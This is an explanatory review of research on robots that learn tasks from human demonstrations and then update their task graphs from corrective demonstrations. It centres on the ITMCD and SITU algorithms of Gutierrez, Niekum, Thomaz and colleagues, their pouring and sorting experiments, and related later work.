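# Andrea Thomaz and Reymundo Gutierrez on robots learning from human corrections

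## How robots are taught by demonstration and why they need correcting later

Learning from demonstration is a way of teaching a robot a task through examples, so that nobody has to program each movement. Suppose a robot has learned this way to pour from a pitcher into a mug and then return the pitcher to the table, and every example began with an open pitcher. The robot will fail if the pitcher has a closed lid, because no example covered taking one off, but what it learned about pouring is still good. Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues developed a method for this situation in *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations* (2018). A person shows the robot how to take off the lid, and the robot modifies the task it has already learned instead of relearning it from scratch.

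Reymundo Gutierrez and Scott Niekum were then in the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, Andrea Thomaz was in electrical and computer engineering there, and Vivian Chu was in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing. The work took place in two Austin labs, Thomaz's Socially Intelligent Machines lab and the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab. Since finishing a doctorate at MIT in 2006, Thomaz has worked on what the lab calls socially guided machine learning, which aims to make robots that can learn from people who know the job but have never studied robotics. Correction suits that aim because the person nearby when a robot fails is rarely an engineer.

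### Teaching by moving the arm

A vacuuming robot needs little more than a flat floor, so its owner can press one button and leave. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) contrasts it with a robot that would load the dishwasher and put things away. Every kitchen has its own layout and rules, such as never putting the red-handled knife in the dishwasher because it will rust. The manufacturer cannot know these rules and the owner usually cannot program, so the owner needs another way to teach the robot. Demonstration helps, but a teacher cannot show the robot every situation in advance, just as a programmer cannot list them all.

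For the pouring task, the researchers used kinesthetic teaching, in which a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot records. Their robot, Poli, has a six-jointed arm that compensates for its own weight, which makes it easier to move. Kinesthetic teaching largely avoids the correspondence problem, the difficulty of translating the movements of a human body into those of a machine with different joints. Because the robot's own arm makes the movement during teaching, the robot is able to perform it. However, the teacher must be in the room, contact with the robot must be safe, and an arm with many joints is awkward to steer smoothly.

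Poli recorded its movements continuously. A robot can instead store only keyframes, a few recorded poses that together stand for a whole movement, and fill in the path between them. Gutierrez, Niekum, Elaine Schaertl Short and Thomaz chose keyframes for their 2018 follow-up, *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations*, saying that novices teach more successfully with them and citing Akgun, Cakmak and Jiang's *Keyframe-based Learning from Demonstration* (2012). Results were more mixed in a companion study from the same group as the 2012 paper, *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching* (2012), in which Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues had 34 students with no robotics experience teach a humanoid robot named Simon. On skills with a definite goal, such as stacking a block or closing a box, 16 of them succeeded fully with continuous recording and only 9 with keyframes. People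 using keyframes often forgot to record the poses that would have steered the arm around an obstacle. Keyframes did better on gestures like a salute, where two animation experts preferred the results on average. More importantly for later correction, a person can go back and edit keyframes one at a time.

### The task as a graph

Pouring is several movements in a row, and the robot has to store the order as well as the movements. It does so in a task model, its stored account of the task. The units of the model are primitives, reusable steps such as grasping or pouring, each with rules for when it may start and how the robot carries it out. The model itself is a finite state automaton (FSA), a graph whose nodes are the primitives and whose edges are the permitted transitions between them. With labels added for a human reader, the model for an open pitcher might look like this:

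reach for the pitcher → grasp it → carry it to the mug → pour → set it back on the table

In the actual experiment the nodes carry only numbers, because the software found the steps in the recordings without anyone naming them.

Gutierrez and colleagues give each primitive four parts. Write *s* for the state, meaning what the robot can observe, and *a* for the action it takes. In the pouring task the state includes the distances between gripper, pitcher and mug and their heights above the table, and the action is the velocity of the gripper and its fingers. Primitive number *i* is then

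z_i = { P_init(s), P_term(s), P_dyn(s′ | s, a), π(a | s) }

P_init gives the probability that the primitive can begin in state *s*, and P_term the probability that it should end there. P_dyn predicts the next state *s′* from the current state and action. The policy, π, picks the action. At each time step, the robot compares the primitive it is running with those that the edges allow next, and runs whichever is most likely. A robot running "grasp" can therefore switch to "set it back on the table" only if an edge leads there.

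The robot can't handle the lid because its graph has no node for removing it, and changing the settings of the existing nodes won't add that step. A good repair adds one or more nodes at the start of the chain and keeps the old chain after them.

### Correcting instead of starting over

In a corrective demonstration, a person shows the robot how to succeed in a new situation where its existing task model fails. Gutierrez and Niekum define it more narrowly, as a partial demonstration given at or near the point of failure. The pouring experiment used longer demonstrations that ran from the closed lid to the end of the task. Either way, a correction usually mixes steps the robot has already modelled with steps it has not.

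Teaching from scratch means building a task model from new demonstrations without using the earlier model. It is simple and it works, but the teacher has to show the pouring again to teach the robot about the lid. This approach remained common long after 2018. In *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks for Guided Learning*, Diehl, Chakraborti and Ramirez-Amaro (2023) still described full demonstrations as the usual requirement, even where the robot knew parts of the task. Their robot searches for the smallest change in the starting conditions that would let it finish with the skills it has, and the person then demonstrates only how to make that change. (For the closed pitcher, the change would presumably be "lid off".) In their tests and a pilot user study, this cut demonstration time by 61%. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025)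 also treats teaching as a repeated process, with as few as three demonstrations in the first round and further rounds when needed.

Correcting a robot can save time, and a teacher who has watched the learner fail may also teach better. Chernova and Thomaz describe an experiment by Zang and colleagues in which people taught a program to play a small version of Pac-Man. One group demonstrated 30 games in a row. The other demonstrated 15, let the program practise for a while out of sight, and then watched it play. They could pause, rewind and show what it should have done up to 15 times. From about the sixtieth game, the second group's programs did better by a statistically significant margin. In interviews, 70% of that group said they had changed how they taught during the session, and those who had taught poorly early on caught up with the others. The game's grid of 7 by 8 squares is much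 simpler than a kitchen. The second group also watched the learner as well as correcting it, so the experiment does not isolate the value of correction. It does suggest that people can give better demonstrations than those collected in one batch at the start.

Gutierrez and colleagues ask how a robot can efficiently update its task model when new information "may or may not fit into the policy defined by the existing model". Suppose the person removes the lid and then grasps the pitcher from slightly further left than in the original lessons. The lid removal is new and the grasp is probably the old one done a little differently, but the recording does not label them that way. If the robot treats every small variation as a new step, its graph fills with near-duplicates and it may be unable to tell which one to run. If it matches new actions to old steps too readily, it will merge the lid removal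 into the grasp and damage a primitive that used to work.

### What earlier methods could correct

Several methods before 2018 let a person improve a single skill, so this question hardly comes up, since everything the person does concerns that skill. In the study with Simon, Akgun and colleagues let people step through the keyframes of a skill by voice command and change, add or delete them. In one condition, participants received a skill that narrowly failed, for instance by touching a spot a few centimetres off, and repaired it. This gave the best results in the study, with 14 of 22 people achieving full success, compared with 10 of the same 22 when they edited a skill they had first taught themselves. Participants always did the repair condition last, when they had the most practice, so experience may explain some of the gain. Twelve participants found it easier to start from the rough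 skill, five found it harder, and five saw no difference.

In *Iterative Learning of Grasp Adaptation through Human Corrections* (2012), Sauser, Argall and colleagues wanted the hand of the iCub, a humanoid robot with touch sensors in its fingertips, to give way when someone pushed the object it held, without dropping it. A teacher first demonstrated a grasp, then pressed or pulled on the robot's fingers to show how far they could move. Because the teacher's touch distorted the fingertip sensor readings, the robot then replayed the corrected poses alone, recorded new readings, and retrained its model on them. The teacher could repeat this cycle as often as they liked.

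A third approach spares the teacher from having to perform well. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, asked people only for a path slightly better than the one the robot proposed. The person either clicked on a better path in a ranked list or pushed the arm to move one waypoint, say to keep a knife away from a vase of flowers. The robot scores a path *y* in a scene *x* as

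s(x, y; w) = w · φ(x, y)

where φ lists measurable features of the path, such as its distance from fragile objects, and *w* holds the weight of each. When the person prefers a path ȳ, the robot shifts *w* in the direction φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y), towards whatever the better path had more of. Jain and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the user's ideal path shrinks at the same rate as it would if the person had demonstrated ideal paths all along. They tested the method on 16 grocery-checkout tasks, and it carried over to tasks the robot had not seen. But it learns how to move an object, and has no way to learn that a lid must come off first.

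Niekum, Chitta and colleagues had already addressed the order of steps in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration* (2013), in which they taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to screw a leg into a small IKEA table. The software used a statistical model to cut recordings of eight kinesthetic demonstrations into segments and group similar ones, then built a finite-state automaton (FSA) from them. When the robot went wrong, the user pressed a button to stop it and demonstrated the rest of the task. One correction dealt with a missed grasp. Another dealt with a leg that lay too far away to grasp at the right point, and the user showed the robot how to pull it closer and take hold of it again.

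The corrections raised the number of successes from seven in ten trials to nine. Both new successes came in the three trials where the leg was too far away, all of which the robot had failed before. In the three trials where the leg was at a difficult angle, the robot succeeded every time both before and after the corrections, but it needed four small assists from the operator instead of eight. In the four ordinary trials it also succeeded every time before and after, with about as many assists. The corrections therefore helped in the situations they addressed and did no visible harm elsewhere. This is encouraging, but ten trials are few, and the researchers had arranged the hard ones to resemble the corrections. Most of the remaining assists dealt with small perceptual errors while the robot was inserting the screw. Further corrections did not help with those, because the errors followed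 no pattern that the robot could learn.

This method could therefore have given the pouring robot a new branch for the lid, but it could not build on the existing segmentation. After each round of corrections, Niekum and colleagues pooled the new recordings with all the old ones, cut everything into segments from scratch, and rebuilt the FSA. They started over because new data might require quite different cuts, and they did not want the old ones to bias the result. But the segmentation relies on repeated random sampling, which is slow and, as Gutierrez and colleagues point out, has no built-in rule for when to stop. The amount of data to process also grows with every correction.

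Other systems could change the structure of a task, but some needed a reward function, a numerical measure of success that someone has to define beforehand. One tested candidate graphs in large numbers of simulated runs. In another, by Kappler and colleagues, the robot could learn a new recovery skill, but a person had to specify where it belonged in the graph. None of these requirements suits a person in a kitchen who wants to correct the robot quickly. No method could yet take such a correction, work out which parts were new, and fit them into the existing graph without a hand-written reward, a hand-drawn structure or a new segmentation of all the robot's recordings.

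## How the two algorithms turn a correction into a changed task

Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations (ITMCD), the 2018 method, separates new steps from old ones by building several altered versions of the task model. It fits each version to the recordings and keeps the one that best balances accuracy against simplicity.

### Three kinds of edit

Gutierrez and colleagues let ITMCD change the graph in three ways. It can modify nodes by adjusting the numbers inside existing primitives, such as those that determine when a step may start. It can add nodes. It can also add edges, so that the robot may go from one existing step to another that never followed it before. Each candidate correction specifies all three, for example "add two nodes, leave the old ones as they are, and add no edges between old nodes".

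The number of candidates follows from these choices. Modifying nodes is either allowed or not, and so is adding edges. If the algorithm may add up to K nodes, there are K + 1 options for how many, counting zero. One of the combinations changes nothing, so it drops out:

2 × 2 × (K + 1) − 1 = 4K + 3

With at most one new node there are 7 candidates, and with at most three there are 15. The number stays this small because which node to modify and where to add an edge are determined during fitting, not specified by the candidate. Trying every possible set of edges would be impractical, since a chain of five nodes lacks 16 of its 20 possible edges, and those 16 alone give 65,536 combinations.

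Handling the closed lid requires new nodes. ITMCD could instead extend "reach for the pitcher" to cover removing the lid, but then one primitive would have to describe two quite different movements. The algorithm cannot rule this out by common sense, so it needs a score that favours the right candidate.

### Turning the graph into probabilities

Each candidate's score depends on how probable the recorded movements are under that candidate. To calculate this, ITMCD converts the FSA into a state transition auto-regressive hidden Markov model (STARHMM), a probabilistic model in which the robot is always in some phase that is not directly observed. The phase affects how the state changes and which phase can come next.

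The model comes from *Towards Learning Hierarchical Skills for Multi-Phase Manipulation Tasks* (2015), in which Kroemer, Daniel and colleagues used it to teach a robot named Darias to grasp a box with both arms. Phases in their work differ in the effects of the robot's actions. For example, moving a hand sideways shifts the box only if the hand is touching it. The software found five phases from two demonstrations.

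In ITMCD each phase corresponds to one primitive, and most of the conversion is direct copying. A primitive's termination classifier becomes the probability that the phase ends in a given state. Its dynamics model becomes the rule for how the state changes during the phase, which is linear with random noise:

s′ = A·s + B·a + noise, where the noise has covariance Σ

The matrices A, B and Σ are different for each primitive. The conversion does not use the fourth part of a node, the policy, and ITMCD trains the policies of new primitives at the end.

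Only the initiation classifiers need extra work, because several steps may be ready to start at once. Write T(i) for the set of phases that may follow phase *i*. When phase *i* ends in state *s*, the probability that phase *j* comes next is

P(j | s, i) = P_init,j(s) · P(j | i) / Σ_k P_init,k(s) · P(k | i), summed over all k in T(i)

Each permitted phase gets a share of the probability in proportion to how well the current state suits its start. The factor P(j | i) reflects how often *j* followed *i* in the past, or is the same for every permitted phase if past transitions weren't counted. Phases outside T(i) have probability zero.

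The candidates differ in which phases T(i) contains and which parameters the fitting may change. By default, T(i) contains the phase itself and its children in the graph. Allowing new edges permits transitions between all the old nodes. Allowing new nodes permits transitions from any old node to a new one, and from a new one to any node. If a candidate does not allow node modification, the parameters of the old primitives stay fixed, so a candidate that only adds nodes cannot damage the robot's existing model of pouring.

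### Fitting each candidate

The recordings contain states and actions but no labels for the phases. ITMCD therefore uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model with hidden parts, and runs it on the old and the new demonstrations together. EM alternates between two calculations:

- Using the current parameters, it works out how probable each phase is at every moment of every recording, given everything recorded before and after that moment.
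- It then refits the parameters of each phase, giving each moment a weight equal to the probability that the phase was running. For the dynamics this is a weighted linear regression, and for starting and ending it is a weighted logistic regression.

The new parameters change the probabilities, so EM repeats both calculations until the results settle. Kroemer and colleagues note that EM settles on a local optimum, a solution that no small change would improve but that may be far from the best one. A good starting point is therefore important.

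The old primitives have a starting point in the existing model. For new primitives, ITMCD finds the moments in the correction that fit none of the clusters of states and actions it learned from the original lessons. In the pouring task, these should come mostly from the lid removal. ITMCD divides these anomalous moments into K groups and starts one new primitive from each. If the person also grasped the pitcher in an unusual way, some of the grasp may be among the anomalies too, so the new primitives would start out partly fitted to a movement that an old one should cover.

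Kroemer and colleagues clustered moments by which surfaces were touching. That method can't distinguish two steps that involve the same contacts, so in ITMCD, Gutierrez and colleagues instead cluster states and actions with a mixture of Gaussian distributions.

### Back to a graph

ITMCD next turns each fitted model back into a graph. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for this kind of model, to find the most likely sequence of phases for the correction. It then collapses repeats, so that 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3, and merges the result with the existing FSA. If the sequence contains 2, 7, 4 and 7 is new, the graph gains a node 7 with an edge from 2 and another to 4.

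Suppose that reaching, grasping, carrying, pouring and setting back are nodes 1 to 5, and that the best account of the lid removal takes two new nodes, 6 and 7. A successful merge gives

6 → 7 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5

and leaves the old chain intact behind the new steps. If the Viterbi algorithm instead assigns part of the old grasp to node 7, the sequence might run 6, 7, 1, 7, 3, and the merged graph would contain a loop between 1 and 7. A mistake about a few seconds of movement can therefore damage the order of the whole task.

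### Choosing a candidate

A model with more nodes will usually fit the recordings better, even if the extra nodes describe nothing but small accidents of movement. ITMCD therefore compares its candidates by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. The algorithm selects the model with the lowest score. For this comparison, each model may use only transitions that are edges in its finished graph. Gutierrez and colleagues calculate L from the corrective demonstrations, so the original lessons affect the score only through the parameters that EM fitted to them.

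The figures below are invented. In the first case, the person grasps the pitcher slightly further left than before. In the second, the person removes a lid.

| What was different | Candidate | k | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp further left | Modify the old grasp | 1,500 | −4,000 | **11,000** |
| Grasp further left | Add a second grasp | 1,760 | −3,900 | 11,320 |
| Lid removal | Modify an old step | 1,500 | −6,000 | 15,000 |
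| Lid removal | Add a new step | 1,760 | −4,100 | **11,720** |

The extra node adds 260 parameters in both cases, so it has to raise ln L by more than 260 to be worth including. A node for a second grasp fits the recording better but raises ln L by only 100, which is too little. A node for the lid raises it by 1,900, which is far more than enough.

These parameter counts are roughly those of the real task. The pouring robot's state has ten numbers and its action has four, so each primitive has 100 entries in A, 40 in B and 100 in Σ, plus the weights of its two classifiers. The count includes the classifier weights again for every edge that leads into the node, so a new edge also raises the count, though by much less than a new node does.

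The penalty is weaker than it looks, however, because the log-likelihood adds up over every time step of a recording, while the penalty for a new node is fixed. If the corrections contain 5,000 time steps, an average improvement in log-likelihood of about 0.05 per step is enough to offset the penalty for 240 extra parameters. A small difference in how someone moved can therefore easily justify a new node when the recordings are long and finely sampled. AIC also only ranks the candidates against one another, so one of them gets the lowest score even if they all describe the correction badly. Gutierrez and colleagues call AIC an approximation and say that they were exploring a full Bayesian comparison of the models.

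### Too slow for someone who is waiting

EM stops once its results settle and starts from the model the robot already has, both improvements on the repeated random sampling that Niekum and colleagues used in 2013. But ITMCD still fits every candidate to all the demonstrations the robot has received. With up to three new nodes, each correction requires 15 rounds of fitting, and later corrections take longer because there are more recordings to fit.

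Later in 2018, Gutierrez and Niekum made this criticism of their own method and others in the field. They wrote that approaches that work through the whole dataset or model create "interactive bottlenecks" and limit how fast a robot can take corrections.

### Changing only the part that matters

Their answer was State-Indexed Task Updates (SITU), which uses the current state of the world to find the small part of the graph that a correction concerns. SITU's nodes are simpler than ITMCD's. Each has a policy and a classifier for when the step can begin, but no separate model of how the step ends or how the state changes.

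SITU first cuts the correction into segments, then goes through them in order while keeping track of the last primitive the robot executed. For each segment it does the following:

1. It finds the applicable primitives, meaning those whose classifiers respond to the state in which the segment begins.
2. It merges any applicable primitives that have come to do much the same thing, and reconnects the merged ones to the rest of the graph.
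3. It checks whether the segment is an instance of one of these primitives.
4. If so, it retrains that primitive with the new data. If not, it creates a new primitive from the segment.
5. It adds an edge from the last executed primitive to the one it has just retrained or created, which then becomes the last executed primitive for the next segment.

Suppose the robot has reached for a closed pitcher and the person stops it there, takes off the lid and grasps the pitcher. "Grasp" may well be applicable, since the hand is already next to the pitcher, but taking off a lid is a different movement, so SITU creates a new node with an edge from "reach". It trains the new node's classifier using the closed pitcher as an example of when to start, and the states in which the robot used to start grasping as examples of when not to.

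The next segment does match "grasp", so SITU retrains "grasp" and adds an edge to it from the lid removal. This time the negative examples include the starting states of the other steps that can follow "reach". One of these is now the closed pitcher, so the robot also gets evidence that it should not grasp while the lid is on. The person can stop here without demonstrating the pouring again, because the old edges still lead on from "grasp".

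These steps can make all three of ITMCD's edits without listing candidates. A segment that matches nothing adds a node, each step forward can add an edge, and merging and retraining modify existing nodes.

Success depends heavily on the classifiers. If the classifier for "grasp" does not mark it as applicable once the lid is off, perhaps because the hand is now further away, SITU adds a duplicate instead of reusing it. A later correction can merge the two, but only if both are applicable in the same state. The robot must also be able to observe whether the pitcher is open, or the classifiers cannot determine whether to grasp it or remove the lid.

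### The version for keyframes

SITU works with any kind of policy, as long as there is some way to tell whether a segment is an instance of it. Gutierrez and Niekum developed a version for keyframes. In this version, each policy is a hidden Markov model over the gripper's poses relative to a reference object, such as the cup. The model's hidden states represent the "true" keyframes behind slightly different demonstrations. To carry out a step, the robot draws a sequence of keyframes from the model and plans a path between them.

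To match a segment to a policy, SITU joins the segment's keyframes with straight lines and trains a small model on the resulting path. It then clusters this model with the applicable policies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the model falls in the same cluster as an existing policy, SITU treats the segment as an instance of that policy.

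A new segment begins whenever the reference object changes, and SITU relies on the teacher to name that object. Gutierrez and Niekum suggest taking the name from what people say as they demonstrate, such as "get the cup", as other researchers had already done. For the pitcher, the teacher might say "the lid" and then "the pitcher". If the teacher said "the pitcher" throughout, the lid removal and the grasp would fall in a single segment, and SITU would probably store them as one new primitive and miss the old grasp inside it. Gutierrez and Niekum note that performance depends on segmenting demonstrations consistently.

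### What the local method gives up

SITU should be faster because it does no work on parts of the graph that the correction does not affect, but the 2018 paper contains no measurements of this, only a plan for a user study. ITMCD can compare a candidate that adds a node with one that extends an existing node, and evaluate both on the whole correction. SITU cannot make this comparison because it settles each segment before moving to the next and does not go back. If it matches the lid removal to the wrong primitive, the next edge starts from the wrong place.

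SITU does not penalize complexity either. A slightly different grasp becomes a new node if it differs enough from earlier movements for the clustering to separate them. ITMCD has a similar problem because it is sensitive to small variations, so neither algorithm can reliably tell a new step from an old one done a little differently.

In *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues raise another doubt about local updates. When SITU retrains an existing primitive, they say, one demonstration may not change it enough, and the person may have to repeat the correction. Their own robot stores each task as a script of named steps that a user can edit by speaking. In one case, the robot held a knife straight out, beyond the user's reach. The user told it to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me", and the change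 took effect immediately. But an instruction like this relies on actions the robot already has. "Take the lid off first" works only if the robot can already take off lids, whereas a demonstration supplies the movement.

More recent systems let the person decide whether something is new. In *See and Switch*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that measures a voltage by touching a probe to a contact, which fails if a closed door covers the contact. The robot compares the view from a camera near its gripper with images from earlier runs. If the view looks unfamiliar, the person can demonstrate a new branch, such as opening the door, and the software splits the old step at that point and attaches the branch. The person can instead give a thumbs-up to say that the old movement is still fine, in which case the software leaves the graph unchanged and adds the new images to its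 training data.

This replaces the hardest inference in ITMCD and SITU with a quick question, and I expect most people to know whether a closed door calls for a different action. The robot must still choose the right branch by itself next time. Vanc and colleagues report up to 90.6% accuracy for that choice in tests with eight novice users and three tasks, with the moments of decision marked by hand.

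### No goal to check against

Neither ITMCD nor SITU uses a reward, which was a deliberate choice, and neither specifies what the whole task should achieve. ITMCD does include limited information about the goals of individual steps. Its termination classifiers learn where each step ends, and in one of the two ways of building the first graph, a user supplies examples of the state each step should reach. But ITMCD never uses the classifiers or the examples to judge a correction.

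The "best" model in ITMCD is therefore the one that describes the person's movements most concisely. If the person mistakenly drops the lid into the mug and then pours, a model that includes the mistake will score well. SITU would store the mistake as a new primitive. Neither algorithm checks whether the person has shown the robot the right thing to do.

*Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* comes closer to giving the robot a goal. Its software infers a subgoal for each step using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what a behaviour was meant to achieve. The robot can then check whether it has reached the subgoal before moving on, and can use a recovery at other points in the same step. But the software infers the subgoals from the demonstrations too, and assumes that the demonstrator reached every one, so after a bad demonstration the robot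 could pass its own check even with the lid in the mug.

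## What the experiments found, and how correction compares with teaching from scratch

Gutierrez and colleagues first used a simulated sorting game to check whether AIC would select a sensible edit from a short list, and it did well. They then ran the whole ITMCD algorithm on real recordings from Poli, and it produced a correct task graph in 4 of 25 attempts.

### Sorting blocks in simulation

The simulated world has a table, three bins and a gripper that a person moves with a mouse. When a coloured block appears on the table, the person drops it in the bin of the same colour and returns the gripper to its starting place. Experts, including one of the paper's authors, gave all the demonstrations, and each test used a single correction.

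The researchers tested each kind of edit in a separate experiment. To test adding nodes, they built three models, which could sort red blocks, red and green blocks, or all three colours, and used AIC to choose among them for a correction in each colour. To test modifying nodes, they started with a robot that could sort red blocks from only one half of the table and showed it a block on the other half. The robot could either widen the conditions for starting its existing sorting step or add a second sorting step. To test adding edges, they started with a robot that could pick up and sort red blocks but could sort a blue block only if it was already in the gripper. The robot could either connect its existing grasp to the blue sorting step or learn another grasp.

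| Correction | Winner | AIC | Runner-up | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a red block | Red only | −17,717 | Red and green | −10,534 |
| Sort a green block | Red and green | −2,492 | All three colours | 3,859 |
| Sort a blue block | All three colours | 5,191 | Red and green | 7,300 |
| Sort from the left half | Widen the old step | −13,878 | Add a step | −11,641 |
| Sort from the right half | Widen the old step | −10,874 | Add a step | −8,153 |
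| Pick up a blue block | Add an edge | −772 | Add a second grasp | −380 |

A lower score is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable. Scores can be negative because the likelihood of continuous measurements is a probability density, which can exceed 1.

AIC selected the simplest adequate model all six times. All three models in the first row can sort a red block, and AIC selected the one with no unused parts. When the correction showed a green block, the red-only model got an infinitely bad score because it gave that sequence of movements zero probability. Where the choice was between a smaller change and a new step or grasp, Gutierrez and colleagues say the new step or grasp improved the fit, but not enough to offset AIC's penalty for the extra parameters.

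The results are clean, but they come from an easy version of the problem. ITMCD is supposed to generate its own candidate models and fit each one to the recordings, whereas here the researchers supplied two or three plausible models in advance. The experiments therefore tested whether AIC works for selecting a good existing model, but not whether ITMCD can build one.

### Pouring with a real robot

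For the full test, the researchers recorded five demonstrations of the pouring task with the lid closed. They then trimmed a copy of each recording by hand to start after the lid was off, which gave them five "lid open" recordings. Each trial built a starting model from four trimmed recordings and corrected it with four full ones. Each set of four could be chosen in five ways, which gave 5 × 5 = 25 datasets.

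ITMCD chose to add nodes in all 25. That is the right kind of edit, but none of the datasets called for a different one, so the test could not show whether ITMCD would add nodes when it shouldn't. The graphs themselves were much less reliable:

- Four were correct, with a chain of new nodes for the lid in front of the old pouring steps. The number of new nodes varied.
- Nine were partly correct, meaning that the graph would have been right if ITMCD had left out the sequence from one of the four corrections.
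- Twelve were wrong, with loops where ITMCD had confused or repeated steps.

Gutierrez and colleagues judged only the graphs. They report no trials in which Poli went on to open the lid and pour.

ITMCD's four fully correct graphs all came from the five datasets in which the four corrections were untrimmed versions of the same four recordings used to teach the starting model. In each of the other 20 datasets, one of the corrections was a recording whose pouring the robot had not learned from.

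The paper gives the remaining results as 12 out of 21 wrong and 9 out of 21 partly correct, although there were only 20 mismatched datasets. 21 is the total number of updates that were not correct (25 − 4), so it includes the one matched dataset that failed. The paper does not say whether that one was wrong or partly correct, so the exact split among the 20 is unknown.

A single odd recording cannot explain the failures, because each of the five recordings was the unfamiliar one in four of the mismatched datasets, and ITMCD never incorporated any of them correctly. The cause seems to be small differences between recordings of the same movement. In a matched dataset, everything after the lid removal is an exact copy of what the robot learned from, so the old primitives fit it well and only the lid removal is left for the new nodes to model. A separate recording of someone pouring is slightly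 faster or higher in places. Over a long recording, such differences can be enough for the new nodes to replace the old primitives in parts of the pouring movement.

This fits the paper's diagnosis that the model is biased towards treating small changes in a movement as part of a new primitive. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest making the primitives more general, perhaps by modelling how a whole movement unfolds over time instead of predicting single steps, but they did not test this. Judging by the nine partly correct graphs, a simpler remedy might be to ignore any sequence that only one correction supports. But then a person would have to show the robot everything at least twice.

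Outside an experiment, nobody repeats an old movement exactly, so the condition in which ITMCD worked would not occur. Even the mismatched datasets were easier than real use, because three of their four corrections still repeated the pouring that the robot had learned from, while all four corrections from a person at home with a closed pitcher would be new.

### Whether correction saves the teacher any work

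Gutierrez and colleagues did not compare ITMCD with teaching from scratch, and their pouring test could not have shown that correction takes less teaching. Each correction covered the whole task, so the robot received four complete demonstrations, as many as the researchers used to build each starting model. They could have used the same four corrections and the same procedure to build a closed-lid model directly, without the earlier demonstrations. That would have been less work for the teacher, though the resulting model might not have worked with an open pitcher, which is a reason to keep the old one.

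Gutierrez and Niekum proposed the missing comparison for SITU. They planned to recruit people on campus who had never taught a robot and let them practise with keyframes. The participants would then teach tasks such as pouring from a pitcher or scooping the contents of one bowl into another. The researchers would change each task so that the robot failed, for instance by adding a lid, and the changes would cover all three kinds of edit. They would compare the number and length of the demonstrations people needed to correct the robot with those needed to teach the changed task from scratch. They also planned to compare the corrected models with models built from all the recordings at once, to see whether SITU's local updates lose anything.

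A search found no reported results from this study and no thesis by Gutierrez. Gutierrez, Short and colleagues returned to the subject in *Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (2019), a three-page paper for a human-robot interaction conference in Daegu, South Korea, but its public record has no abstract or findings. Slides by Niekum, Thomaz and colleagues, titled *Scalable Robot Autonomy through Remote Operator Assistance and Lifelong Learning*, present ITMCD as part of a larger project and still list "human studies of the full system" as a goal for the project's third year.

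The same slides give a reason to include novices in such a study. In another part of the project, researchers compared several methods of learning single skills from demonstration, and the robot performed better when the demonstrator had more experience. Beginners probably move less consistently than the people who made the pouring recordings, and ITMCD performed worst when movements were inconsistent.

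### Correcting the robot's own movement

The closest evidence from Thomaz's lab is a study of how a robot adapts to new tools. In *Human-guided Trajectory Adaptation for Tool Transfer*, Fitzgerald, Short and colleagues (2019) taught a robot arm to sweep pom-poms off a box, hook a box and pull it to a target, and hammer a peg, using three different tools for each task. They then swapped the tool for a scrub-brush or a mug. The robot tried to repeat its old movement, pausing at each keyframe. If the gripper was in the wrong place, the teacher moved it. Otherwise, the teacher confirmed the pose and the robot continued.

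The software looks for one change of position and angle that accounts for most of these corrections, and applies it to the whole movement. It fits two models, one in which the new tool needs a roughly constant change of angle and one in which the gripper must pivot around the tool's tip. It then picks whichever fits better and discards corrections that match neither pattern.

The experiments covered 18 combinations of task, old tool and new tool. After one round of corrections, the robot reached at least 85% of the maximum score in 83% of them, counting the better of the two models after the fact. When the software had to choose the model itself, the robot reached that level in 72%. On average it still did about six times as well as when it repeated the old movement unchanged.

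Carrying a correction over to another task was much harder. Fitzgerald and colleagues took what the robot had learned from one task, for example sweeping with the mug, and applied it to another, such as hooking with the mug. The correction improved on the old movement in only 27.8% of 36 such attempts. Any improvement counted, which is an easier standard than the 85% mark. With the mug, the average result was slightly worse than if the robot had ignored the correction. The correction helped in 41% of the 22 attempts where the two tasks used the tips of the old and new tools in similar ways. People sweep with one part of a tool and hammer with another, so a correction for one part can be wrong for the other.

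This method avoids much of the ambiguity that made ITMCD fail. In the pouring test, each correction was a fresh performance, full of small, meaningless differences. In the tool study, the teacher edited the robot's own attempt, so a pose that needed no change produced a difference of about zero. Fitzgerald and colleagues likewise argue that a new demonstration may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the tool, and that correcting the robot's own movement makes such differences less likely. However, the robot can only adjust a movement it already makes, so it could not learn to take off a lid this way.

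They also expected correction to have the clearest advantage over relearning for a complex task that had taken many demonstrations to teach, because the robot keeps the old task model and changes only its output. But they used the uncorrected movement as their baseline and did not teach the tasks again with the mug, so they did not measure whether relearning would take longer or work better.

### Corrections against more demonstrations

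Researchers have since made a similar comparison with a different type of robot. Many robots now run on a large neural network that turns camera images directly into movements, with no graph of steps. Researchers add corrections to the training data and train the network on old and new recordings together. The usual alternative is to record more full demonstrations and add those. Comparing the two tests whether an hour of a teacher's time is better spent on corrections, though the alternative isn't quite teaching from scratch, because the robot keeps its earlier lessons either way.

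Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, compared corrections with full demonstrations on a two-armed robot that puts a shirt on a hanger and hangs it on a rack. They first trained the robot on full demonstrations. A person then watched it and took over when it was about to fail, moving it back to a familiar position and then showing it how to finish the step. The run ended there to avoid spending time on later steps. To reach the same success rate, this method needed at most half as much human-recorded data as adding full demonstrations. Corrections also beat full demonstrations without requiring the person to move the robot back first, but by less.

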